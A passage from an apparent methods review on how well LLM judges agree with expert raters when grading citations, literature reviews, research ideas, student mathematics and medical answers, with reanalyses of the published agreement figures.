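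If raters prefer any answer with plenty of references, a judge that matches their preferences may have learned to count references. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference using 20,832 votes from a website where researchers ask about scientific literature and choose between two answers with citations. Their statistical model estimates how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature won more often. They compared their results with those of Search Arena, a similar site for general users.

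| Feature | SciArena (researchers) | Search Arena (general users) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Supporting citations | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations (for SciArena, also contradicting ones) | −0.154 | 0.27 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers penalized irrelevant ones. This is a good reason not to validate a citation judge on general users' votes. It is weaker evidence that the researchers checked the sources, because answers with better citations may also be better in other ways. The result also can't validate an LLM as a judge of support, because an LLM, o4-mini, decided which citations were supporting.

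Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and measured citation diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. When an answer's lead in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 points, but the same increase in its lead in total citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points. The second result seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' small positive coefficient for the number of citations, probably because Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so the extra citations were mostly repeats of the same sources. Researchers may prefer answers that draw on several papers to answers that keep citing the same few.

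In a second dataset, with 169 comparisons by annotators at PhD level, a similar increase in mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The four LLM judges did not react as strongly, although they shared the human preference for diverse citations. Only the human raters had access to the sources, which may explain part of the difference. A short program can find every mismatch of this kind, so the judge does not need to check for them.

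Neither analysis had people label whether each source supported its claim. Votes on whole answers reflect too many other things to test a judge on support, so researchers have to ask experts about individual citations, as Hwang and colleagues did in their follow-up.

### Choosing the right source for the field

A real source that supports the claim may still be a poor choice. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists things to check when the claim is medical: the study's design, its date, the population it covers and the authority of the institution behind it. In a small trial by Zhao and colleagues, four researchers complained that commercial chatbots with web search sometimes cited blogs and media articles.

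Patel and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell which references are essential. In their benchmark, systems write the related-work section of a computer science paper, which places the paper among earlier research. The judge reads the paper's original related-work section and marks each reference as important or as one that could be omitted or replaced. A system's reference coverage score is the share of the important references that it cites.

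To validate these labels, the researchers asked computer science doctoral students to choose a paper whose related work they were comfortable with, then name at least six important references and at least six unimportant ones. The table shows the results as shares of more than 130 labels.

| | Judge: important | Judge: not important |
|---|---|---|
| Students: important | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Students: not important | 9.8% | 40.2% |

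The judge agreed with the students on 65.9% of the references. Since the students called half of the references important, chance agreement is 50% and κ is about 0.32. The judge failed to label as important almost half of the references that the students did. Patel and colleagues describe the resulting coverage score as conservative, because the judge seldom labels a reference important when the students thought it unimportant. But a system can omit an important paper without losing points if the judge didn't label that paper important. The students labeled a deliberately balanced sample, so agreement could be different on a complete reference list.

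Citation counts don't solve this problem. The references in the human-written sections had a median of 31 citations, but a few extremely famous ones raised the mean to 478. A judge that treated only highly cited papers as important would reject much of what specialists cite.

It is also hard to judge whether a reference is out of date. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) has a model rate each reference from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, then averages the three scores. A respected but outdated review that gets 5, 5 and 1 would therefore beat a sound recent paper that gets 3, 3 and 4. Researchers should keep timeliness as a separate score and test it against specialists' ratings, because an old paper may still be the standard source in one field and obsolete in another.

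### Can the reader use the citation?

Wu and colleagues compared every statement with every source because they often couldn't tell which source went with which statement. Some models put a footnote after each statement, while others list links at the end of a paragraph. SourceCheckup can give both formats full marks, even though the list leaves the reader more work. With ten statements and six links, a reader may have to make up to 60 comparisons. SourceCheckup also doesn't penalize irrelevant sources, so the researchers report the share of unused links separately.

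Patel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they counted sources up to five sentences away from a claim. Support scores rose with the distance, but they note that readers find such citations harder to verify. A validation study can test usability by giving an expert the answer and its links, without the excerpts the judge sees, and recording whether the expert finds the supporting passage and how long it takes. The expert should have the same access to journals as the intended readers, because a paper that opens on a university network may not open for a farmer or a patient.

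### Dividing the work between programs, judges and experts

| Question | What to automate | What needs a reader from the field |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open links, search archives, match titles and authors with a database, compare citations with the reference list | Books, closed sources and other cases that the program can't resolve |
| Support | Have an LLM judge compare single claims with the full text | Partial support, technical claims and a sample of the claims that the judge accepted |
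| Right source | Collect dates, source types and citation counts | Which sources are essential, outdated or unsuitable for this claim |
| Usability | Test access and locate quoted passages | Whether the passage is easy to find and sufficient for the reader's purpose |

The sample of accepted claims matters because a lenient judge makes most of its errors among those claims. In Hwang and colleagues' follow-up, experts who reviewed only the claims the judge had rejected would have seen about four of its 25 errors.

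A test set should also include known examples of each kind of fault: an invented paper, a real paper that doesn't support the claim, a paper that supports only half of the claim, a superseded paper and a link to the wrong page. Researchers can then report how many of each the judge catches. A judge that finds every invented paper but accepts most half-supported claims might have a respectable overall score, yet it would be no use for deciding whether a reader can trust the citations.

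## Testing the judge on scientific nuance, synthesis and novelty

An answer can have sound citations and no false sentences and still mislead. Suppose somebody asks why leaves make red pigment in autumn, and an answer reads: "The red comes from anthocyanins. They absorb light that could otherwise damage the leaf. Leaves in bright sun often make more of them." Each sentence is defensible, but a reader would conclude that protection from light is the settled explanation. Plant biologists still argue about it, and one rival explanation is that the colour warns insects away. A judge that checked one sentence at a time would miss this problem, but a specialist would mark the answer down for leaving out the dispute.

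Scientific nuance means handling conditions, uncertainty and competing findings correctly, and giving the most weight to what matters most in the field. Synthesis means organising earlier work to show how the approaches relate, instead of listing papers. Novelty means proposing research ideas or questions that go beyond what somebody who knows the literature would think of. To assess novelty, as with completeness, a judge has to compare the answer with the field, but experts can't write a checklist of good ideas that nobody has had yet.

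*LitReview Arena*, the test of systems that write literature reviews, includes a case of missing nuance. An expert compared two AI-written reviews of the brain's dopamine reward system. The expert found the first better organised but preferred the second overall, writing that the first had failed to explain that "there is currently no unified explanation" of the dopamine circuit.

### Experts and a judge on literature reviews

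Most of the topics in *LitReview Arena* come from well-cited surveys of AI research. The researchers recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and used a questionnaire to match them to topics they knew. For each judgement, an expert saw two anonymous drafts in random order and chose the better one, a tie or "both bad" on five dimensions: literature coverage, claim support, structure, suggestions for further research, and overall usefulness as a starting point. The researchers told the experts not to reward fluency, long reference lists or generic calls for future work. They collected about 3,000 judgements, each covering all five dimensions.

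The experts ranked human-written drafts first on every dimension. On overall usefulness, AI drafts won 208 of their 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts (23%). GPT-5.2, the best AI system, nearly matched the human drafts on claim support but was well behind on structure and research suggestions.

The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to an LLM judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, with a short prompt that defined the dimensions. For overall usefulness, the judge rated the human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2,490, while the experts rated them at 1,669 and 1,449. The judge ranked the human drafts eighth of ten. The researchers report a correlation of 0.467 between its ranking and the experts', and conclude that judges can assess coverage moderately well but not synthesis.

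The paper's own figures suggest something else. The table's first three columns of figures give agreement rates from the paper. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' published ratings, excluding the human drafts.

| Dimension | Judge with experts | Experts with each other | Two judges with each other | Rank correlation, nine AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
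| Literature coverage | 59% | 83% | 78% | 0.78 |
| Claim support | 55% | 56% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% | 0.97 |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% | 0.97 |

The judge ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, and it came closest on structure and research suggestions, where it was supposed to be weakest. Nearly all of the disagreement about overall ranking comes from how it judged human drafts. With those drafts included, the published ratings give a correlation of 0.64 for overall usefulness. The reported figure is 0.467, which may use the experts' ranking on the 500 comparisons only. The judge is less reliable on single reviews. It matched the experts on only about 60% of single comparisons, whereas the nine systems are easy to rank because they differ greatly in quality. The 60% slightly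 understates the judge's accuracy, because it got half credit whenever the experts declared a tie or rejected both drafts, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

On claim support and research suggestions, the experts agreed with each other on only 55.6% of comparisons. The judge agreed with them about as often on claim support and more often on research suggestions, so it was no worse than another expert there. It fell far short of the experts' agreement with each other only on coverage and overall usefulness, where they agreed more often. According to the paper's text, experts agreed with each other more than judges agreed with them on structure and research suggestions, but its figures show the reverse. The experts' figures may be very imprecise. All five are multiples of 1/36, which suggests a sample of about 36 comparisons. With a sample of 36, the 95% interval around 55.6%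 runs from roughly 40% to 70%.

The 0.467 is also just one model's score. Without any tuning, GPT-5.4 scored 0.770 on overall usefulness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.809, although GPT-5.4 scored only 0.370 on claim support. A small biology pilot had similar results to the main study. Experts again ranked human drafts first, and structure and research suggestions had the widest gaps of the four specific dimensions. The researchers also built a tuned version of the judge, LitJudge, which belongs with the methods for improving judges.

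### Scientists rating ideas drawn from their own papers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of judges on research ideas. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each preprint's scientific puzzle and background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses. The researchers sent each author five of the proposals for their paper. Authors rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea.

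Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. These 5,259 were under 5% of those invited, though they resembled the others in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web rated the same ideas with the same rubric. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any dimension. The judge with web search did best, and the probability of being true was the easiest dimension for all three.

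The judges' scores also bunched in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists often gave very high or very low marks. When Bao and colleagues encouraged the judges to use the extremes, the standard deviation of the judges' scores rose by only 0.33 points. A judge whose scores all lie between 6 and 7 could still put ideas in the right order, but if it gives most ideas the same whole number, it hasn't ranked those ideas against each other.

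The researchers paired ideas rated by the same scientist and checked which one the judges had scored higher. On novelty, the judges gave the scientist's preferred idea the higher score in only 30–43% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, probably because equal scores counted as errors. When the researchers asked the same judges directly which idea was better, they agreed with the scientist in 53–61% of pairs on novelty, 56–59% on feasibility and 60–61% on probability. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from asking for scores. However, the judges' choices in direct comparisons changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

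Bao and colleagues use peer review as a benchmark. Across 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The paper concludes that existing judges fall short of this. That is true of the judges' scores, but the web-searching judge reached 61% on novelty and probability when it compared ideas directly. The benchmark is loose because the reviewers were judging whole papers.

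The 0.35 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Only one scientist rated each set of ideas, so nobody knows how closely a second scientist would have agreed with the first. If these ratings are as noisy as the creativity ratings of drawings cited in *PainterBench*, where two raters correlated at 0.39, a second scientist would have done little better than the best judge. Some scientists also rate more generously than others, and a judge given no information about the rater can't adjust for that.

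Authors may be poor judges of ideas about their own work because they favour ideas that resemble their own, and the data partly support this concern. Bao and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each AI idea was to the author's hypotheses, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Authors rated an idea that was 0.1 closer about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. They were also more willing to adopt similar ideas, even after the analysis allowed for how they had rated the ideas' quality.

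A defender of the study might argue that these are not grounds for dismissing the quality ratings, because the differences are modest on a nine-point scale and may reflect knowledge as much as vanity.

The authors had already finished their studies, so an idea close to a hypothesis their data supported was more likely to be true and was no longer new to them. In some runs, the researchers also gave the judges each author's own hypotheses. This helped only slightly in most settings, and it made the web-searching judge worse on novelty. It should have helped more if the authors' attachment to their own ideas were the main obstacle. However, the authors' willingness to adopt an idea is a poor reference standard, because their preference for ideas similar to their own remains after allowing for quality. A second specialist on the same topic, who had not written the paper, could resolve much of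 the uncertainty about the authors' bias.

### Research questions that judges liked and experts found narrow

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested LLM judges on research questions, which are simpler to assess than whole ideas because they don't yet involve a method. Models read the papers that a published computer science paper had built on, and each wrote five questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the question that the published paper had pursued. In 50 blinded comparisons, two experts and two LLM judges decided whether GPT-5.5's best question or the reconstructed one was less obvious.

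| Rater | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the reference question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the comparisons and with the judges on 22–40%. Correcting for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater chose each option, gives a κ of about 0.2 between the experts and at most 0.06 between any expert and any judge. The judges' verdicts on single questions were therefore almost useless for predicting the experts' verdicts, though the experts also agreed only weakly with each other.

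The experts explained that many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded like research gaps but were small variations on the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues then prompted the judges to pick the question that was less tied to its sources. The judges chose the reference question in 82% and 90% of cases, so they could detect narrowness when prompted to look for it, but they had not counted it against novelty. A simpler measure, the similarity in meaning between a question and the background papers, missed the narrowness and placed the reference questions closer to the papers than the models' questions.

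The researchers argue that narrowness explains much of the experts' preference, since the judges' verdicts on narrowness matched the first expert's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72–76% of cases. This is weak evidence, because always choosing the reference question would have matched that expert in 78% of cases. It would also have matched the second expert in 56% of cases, compared with 46–50% for the judges.

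A repeat of the experiment makes the explanation look even weaker. With a less restrictive prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions, but the experts still preferred the reference questions in 62% and 56% of cases. One judge still favoured the model's questions (50% to 22%), and the other was almost evenly split (40% to 38%). The Gemini judge's average score for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46 out of 3 as the questions became broader, which suggests that it had scored narrow, specific wording as if it were novelty.

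The design also exaggerates the judges' preference. The comparison used only the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, apparently chosen by the judges' own scores, so the judges were comparing a question they had already scored highly with a fixed reference. The reference questions may have had an advantage with the experts, because Gemini reconstructed each one with knowledge of the paper's contributions and the wording may hint at an approach that worked. A fairer test would pick one of the model's questions at random and have people write the reference questions from the background papers alone.

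### A harder test, because the experts agree

SciArena, the site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, provides stronger evidence of a gap. Zhao and colleagues used its votes to build SciArena-Eval, a test for judges with 2,000 pairs of answers, 500 from each of four broad disciplines, excluding ties. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researcher's choice in 65.1% of pairs. GPT-5 reached 63.2% with high reasoning and 60.6% with medium, and the weakest judge reached 57.5%. The published comparison includes no judge newer than GPT-5, so it provides little evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026.

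The researchers agreed with each other much more often. On a separate sample of 400 pairs, a second expert with a similar background gave the same verdict as the first 82% of the time, with a weighted κ of 0.76. Experts who voted on the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their verdict 94% of the time. Agreement between experts ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare.

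In the simple model from the section on agreement, 82% agreement between experts means that each is right on 90% of pairs. A judge that agrees with them 65.1% of the time would be right on about 69%. The comparison is rough because the two agreement rates come from different samples, but the difference is too large to be explained by disagreement among experts. It reflects everything that researchers value in an answer, so it can't be attributed to nuance or synthesis alone. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving answers written by o3 and found that o3 won by explaining the cited papers in more depth, using more precise terms, covering more ground and organising the material better.

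### A score for rigour may measure something else

A judge that gives separate scores may not measure separate qualities. In *CLIMATEAGENT*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to grade reports on 85 climate data tasks, such as tracking tropical cyclones or mapping drought. The judge compared each report with an expert-written reference and scored it from 1 to 10 on four dimensions.

| System | Readability | Scientific rigour | Completeness | Visual quality |
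|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateAgent | 8.40 | 8.72 | 7.75 | 8.41 |
| GitHub Copilot | 6.68 | 6.89 | 5.62 | 5.87 |
| GPT-5 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 3.34 |

For every system, the average marks for readability and rigour differ by no more than about 0.3 points. Some of this similarity is expected because a system that fails to produce a report does badly on everything, and GPT-5 failed on 35 tasks. But a judge that based its rigour marks on the quality of the writing would produce the same pattern. To test for this, researchers need both experts and the judge to grade the rigour of well-written reports that use the wrong statistical test and clumsy reports that use the right one.

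### Why judges and experts disagree

The judge's low ratings for human drafts in *LitReview Arena* suggest that it prefers machine-written text. But the human drafts may also have differed from the others in length or layout, and experts who recognised human writing may have favoured it. Researchers can test this by having a model rewrite the human drafts without changing their content. If the judge's ratings rise sharply and the experts' don't, the judge was reacting to style. A preference for machine-written text can't explain all the disagreements in this section, because the SciArena answers were all machine-written, and in the novelty study a model had worded the reference questions too.

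There is better evidence that judges give too much weight to features that are easy to see. Hou and colleagues analysed SciArena votes and found that two of four open-weight judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers, while researchers had no significant preference for length. All four judges also rewarded varied citations more than researchers did: a one-standard-deviation lead in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the judges and 1.8 with the researchers. The judges reacted much more strongly to content that the other answer lacked, whether or not it was worth including. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions, so a warning in the prompt is not an adequate remedy.

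Lack of field knowledge is a plausible cause of failures like the dopamine case, where grading correctly requires knowing that the field has no unified account. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the study by Bao and colleagues, web search helped only a little, perhaps because papers rarely state what specialists take for granted. A more direct test would give the judge a specialist's short note on what is disputed and what matters most in the topic, then measure whether the judge agrees more with other specialists.

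Disagreement among experts accounts for some of the low figures, especially for research suggestions and novelty. No judge can closely match both of two experts who choose differently in 40% of cases. More specific questions may help. Two plant physiologists might disagree about whether an answer on red leaves is insightful, but they are much more likely to agree on whether it mentions that the pigment's purpose is disputed. Experts can write such questions before they see any answers, as the superconductivity panel did with its lists of expected findings. They can also delete a hedge or a rival explanation from a good answer and check whether the judge lowers its mark. Chen and colleagues' judges missed about four in five deleted hedges.

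## Testing the judge on correctness and the seriousness of errors

To grade an answer for correctness, a judge has to notice any errors and decide how serious they are. If a judge gives Answer A in the leaf example 4 out of 5 and the physiologist gives it 2, the judge may have missed the mistake about the red pigment, or it may have noticed the mistake and treated it as minor. The score alone doesn't show which. A judge that misses errors needs more knowledge or better sources, while one that notices them but marks them too gently needs the experts' standard for how many points to deduct for each kind of error.

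### Naming an error and still over-scoring the answer

School mathematics is a good place to look for this problem because markers can agree closely on a solution's score. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam solutions from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems. Experts scored them with a rubric that gives points for each step. Four judges scored the same solutions with the rubric and a reference solution in the prompt, and a second human marker also scored 50 of them. Experts marked 224 language-model solutions to the same problems in the same way, and the judges scored those too.

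| Marker | Same score as the expert, students' solutions | Off by two points or more, students' solutions | Off by two points or more, machine-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human marker (50 solutions) | 82% | 0% | – |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

In one problem worth 14 points, students had to simplify a trigonometric function and then use the result. One student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave 11 points, with full credit for some later calculations on the wrong function and partial credit for others. The expert gave 2 because the mistake undermined the proof that followed. In another solution, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general pattern, and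 later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults and gave 10 points out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 student solutions on which Gemini's score was off by two points or more. They attributed 26 of these disagreements to the severity of an error, 20 to gaps in logic and 18 to missing or unusual steps. The true number for severity may be higher, because they counted the sequence solution under logic even though Gemini had identified its faults and only deducted too few points for them.

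Marking policy determines how much credit sound work earns after a mistake, and some examiners would have given the first student more than 2 points. Even when Mao and colleagues included two marked solutions to the same problem in the prompt, which could have shown the judges the policy, Gemini and Qwen matched the expert's score less than 40% of the time. More checking is also unlikely to help a judge that has already found the mistake, and telling Gemini to verify the solution before scoring it raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

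### Three medical studies with high agreement

Researchers have tested judges against experts most extensively in medicine, and some of the results look very good. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on AI-written summaries of patients' records. Seven physicians had rated the summaries on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the patient's notes, the rating instrument and five example ratings. On 40 test summaries, the judge's median rating over seven runs had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' median rating. The judge took 22 seconds per rating, at about five cents each, while a physician took ten minutes.

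The 0.818 comes from a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in leniency, and the researchers report that the judge's scores typically matched the physicians' or exceeded them by one point. This version also estimates the reliability of an average of several raters. If the two medians counted as two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.69 for a single rater, close to the Krippendorff's α of 0.677 that the researchers also report. The 95% interval (0.772–0.854) is too narrow for 40 summaries, which suggests that they pooled the scores for all the attributes, about 360 in total. The result therefore doesn't establish that the judge rates accuracy as well as it rates organisation. On a second task, with 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

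*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges in which an AI assistant responded to real questions from 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic. The questions covered matters such as fasting, medication and wound care. Two physicians sorted each exchange into one of four classes and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received approved clinical guidance and followed the same decision tree as the physicians. It first decided whether the question was within the assistant's remit. If it was, the judge decided whether the answer was accurate, relevant and safe. If it was not, the judge decided whether the assistant had properly declined. The judge chose the same class as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges (κ = 0.852).

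| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The judge passed 10% of the responses that the physicians considered incorrect and failed 5% of those they considered correct. In half of the 50 false alarms, it failed the response for not being specific enough, which is a stricter standard than the physicians applied.

This is strong evidence that the judge can recognise a faulty response in this setting, but the agreement figures don't measure whether it can grade how serious the fault is. All faulty answers to questions within the assistant's scope went into one class, whether they omitted a minor detail or failed to send a patient to the emergency department. That class also included cases where the assistant had no answer, which are easy to recognise. The 35 errors the judge missed all count the same, whatever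 harm they could have done. The assistant and the judge also ran on the same model, so they may be prone to some of the same mistakes.

A third study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), did grade harm. It validated VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, on five dimensions such as whether the chatbot checks for risk and whether it guides the user to human help. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.77 between the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and GPT-4o as judge. A consensus is easier to match than one clinician, so adding the judge to the panel as another rater is a fairer test. This left α almost unchanged, at 0.76.

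The rubric ties each rating, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", to specific behaviour. For example, if a user hints at suicide and the chatbot never asks about suicidal thoughts or safety, the rating is "high potential for harm". The judge only has to detect that the question is missing, because the people who wrote the rubric have already decided how serious that is.

Even with this help, the judges missed some of the most serious failures. The clinicians' consensus assigned "high potential for harm" 106 times, and the four models that Bentley and colleagues tested as judges caught 77–85% of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed most with the consensus overall (α = 0.82) but caught the fewest, 82. GPT-5.2 had an α of 0.78 and caught the most, 90. These differences are small, but a team that chose its judge by overall agreement would have picked the one that caught the fewest high-harm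 cases.

### Five medical tasks, three leading judges

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared judges across five tasks, whereas the studies above each covered one or two. They assembled 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models in earlier studies. They tested eight models as judges, giving them the published rubrics but not training them on the physicians' scores.

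The table shows results for the three commercial models, with weighted κ in brackets. On the two tasks that involve grading lists of possible diagnoses, two scores agree if they differ by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5. On the other tasks, they agree if they differ by at most 10% of the maximum score.

| Task | Answers | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians with each other |
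|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 669 | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnoses for real emergency patients | 719 | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) | 88% (0.66) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 185 | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) | 67% (0.92) |
| Decisions about tests and treatment | 258 | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) | 95% (0.90) |
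| Consultation notes | 248 | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) | 77% (0.83) |

None of the eight models matched the physicians' agreement on all five tasks. GPT-5 didn't match it on any, though it came within two points on two of them. Where several physicians had graded an answer, Buckley and colleagues compared the judges with the physicians' final or average score but compared the physicians with each other individually, which somewhat favours the judges.

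The two statistics sometimes give different results. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini matches the physicians by percentage (68% against 67%) but scores well below them by κ (0.80 against 0.92). On decisions about tests and treatment, the judges look poor by percentage but nearly as good as the physicians by κ. The researchers calculated κ on single questions but the percentage on totals for whole cases, so small errors in the same direction may have added up in the totals.

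The judges also differed in how highly they scored the answers. On diagnostic reasoning, the physicians gave an average of 74% of the maximum score. Gemini also averaged 74%, but GPT-5 averaged 59% and Claude 57%. Claude was much stricter than the physicians on the published cases (71% against 88%) and slightly more lenient on the emergency patients (82% against 78%). A judge that is lenient on one task may therefore not be lenient on another.

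The 185 answers on diagnostic reasoning cover only four medical cases, and the 258 sets of decisions cover only three. A judge that misunderstands one case will misjudge dozens of answers, so the figures may depend as much on the cases as on the kind of task.

### Was the answer cautious enough?

An answer can be wrong because it is overconfident. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply to each. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question, rather than answer confidently as if nothing were missing. Four judges graded all 200 replies, and two independent clinicians graded 50 of them without knowing the judges' grades or which model wrote each reply.

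One clinician accepted 52% of the replies and the other 70%. The table compares each judge with both.

| Judge | Replies accepted | Accepted only by the judge / only by the stricter clinician | Accepted only by the judge / only by the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 17 / 1 | 9 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 16 / 2 | 8 / 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 / 2 | 8 / 7 |
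| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 9 / 2 | 5 / 7 |

All four judges were clearly more permissive than the stricter clinician, and the judge was the more permissive one in nearly all of their disagreements. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the more lenient clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. The clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 replies (κ = 0.47), so the judges had no settled standard of caution to meet.

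How the messages were cut explains much of the gap. Afrasyab found that 38 of the 50 replies answered messages that broke off in the middle of a word. On average, the judges accepted 74% of these replies, while the stricter clinician accepted 42%. For the other 12 replies, to messages that ended at a natural point, the judges accepted 79% and the clinician 83%. The clinician may have expected a reply to point out that the message was visibly incomplete, while the judges required less. Twelve replies are too few to prove this, but the gap is only weak evidence that judges are too permissive about uncertainty in general. A fairer test would remove a relevant fact, such as a pregnancy or a current medicine, and leave a message that still reads naturally.

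### Do visible criteria explain the differences?

*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of automatic judges in health care, proposes that this record is mixed because judges agree with clinicians when the criteria concern concrete, observable features, but agree less when the grader has to assess harm, empathy or context.

Their main evidence is a study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which three experts and five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' median label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus and 99.0% on grammar. They matched it 78.6% of the time on the likelihood of harm, 70.0% on the extent of harm and 48.6% on empathy.

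These figures fit the explanation but are a weak test of it, because the labels were very unevenly distributed. Genovese and colleagues warn that high overall agreement can then hide the fact that a judge misses rare, serious failures. A better sign is that the models flagged almost all of 35 plausible answers that the researchers had made to contradict the consensus, so they could apparently detect many false claims, or at least planted ones.

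The surgical study and VERA-MH also fit this pattern, since both gave the judge explicit rules about what to look for. In VERA-MH, however, the judges graded risk fairly well once clinicians had defined it in terms of behaviour that a reader can see.

Several results don't fit this pattern. Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight judges on German clinical texts and found some of the largest disagreements with experts on criteria that seem easy to observe. The judge they chose as best aligned rated nearly all summaries of clinical reports as more succinct than the experts did, by an average of 1.3 points on a five-point scale. However, all the judges rated the succinctness of nursing-record summaries about as well as the human raters did. The chosen judge also over-rated accuracy on both kinds of summary. Some judges did as well as the human raters on whether a report summary was useful,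 even though rating usefulness surely requires more professional judgment than rating length.

The explanation may go wrong by sorting criteria into visible and invisible ones, because grading on a scale always involves both observing a feature and applying a standard to it. Anyone can see how long a summary is, but deciding how short it should be for a busy doctor takes professional judgment. Similarly, a judge can find a false statement in a summary and still disagree with experts about how many points to deduct for it.

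Even this version can't explain why agreement changes when the criteria stay the same. Mao and colleagues' judges graded students' and machine-written mathematics solutions with the same rubrics, but Gemini was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' solutions and 12.8% of the machine-written ones. Claude used the same diagnosis scale for published cases and emergency patients, but agreed with physicians on 74% of answers for the published cases and 91% for the emergency patients. In the mathematics study, the students' errors were more varied and less predictable to language models than the machines', which may have made them harder to grade. Untidy presentation doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly graded solutions in a standard style, the judge was still off by two points or more on 89% of them.

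The type of task doesn't reliably predict agreement either. On decisions about tests and treatment, which involve weighing risks, the κ values of all three commercial judges came close to the physicians' own. Two of the three had their lowest agreement on the 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, even though it breaks the grading into parts. Observable criteria probably help, but a team can't use them to predict whether a particular judge will agree with experts on a given set of answers.

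### What happens when a judge replaces the panel

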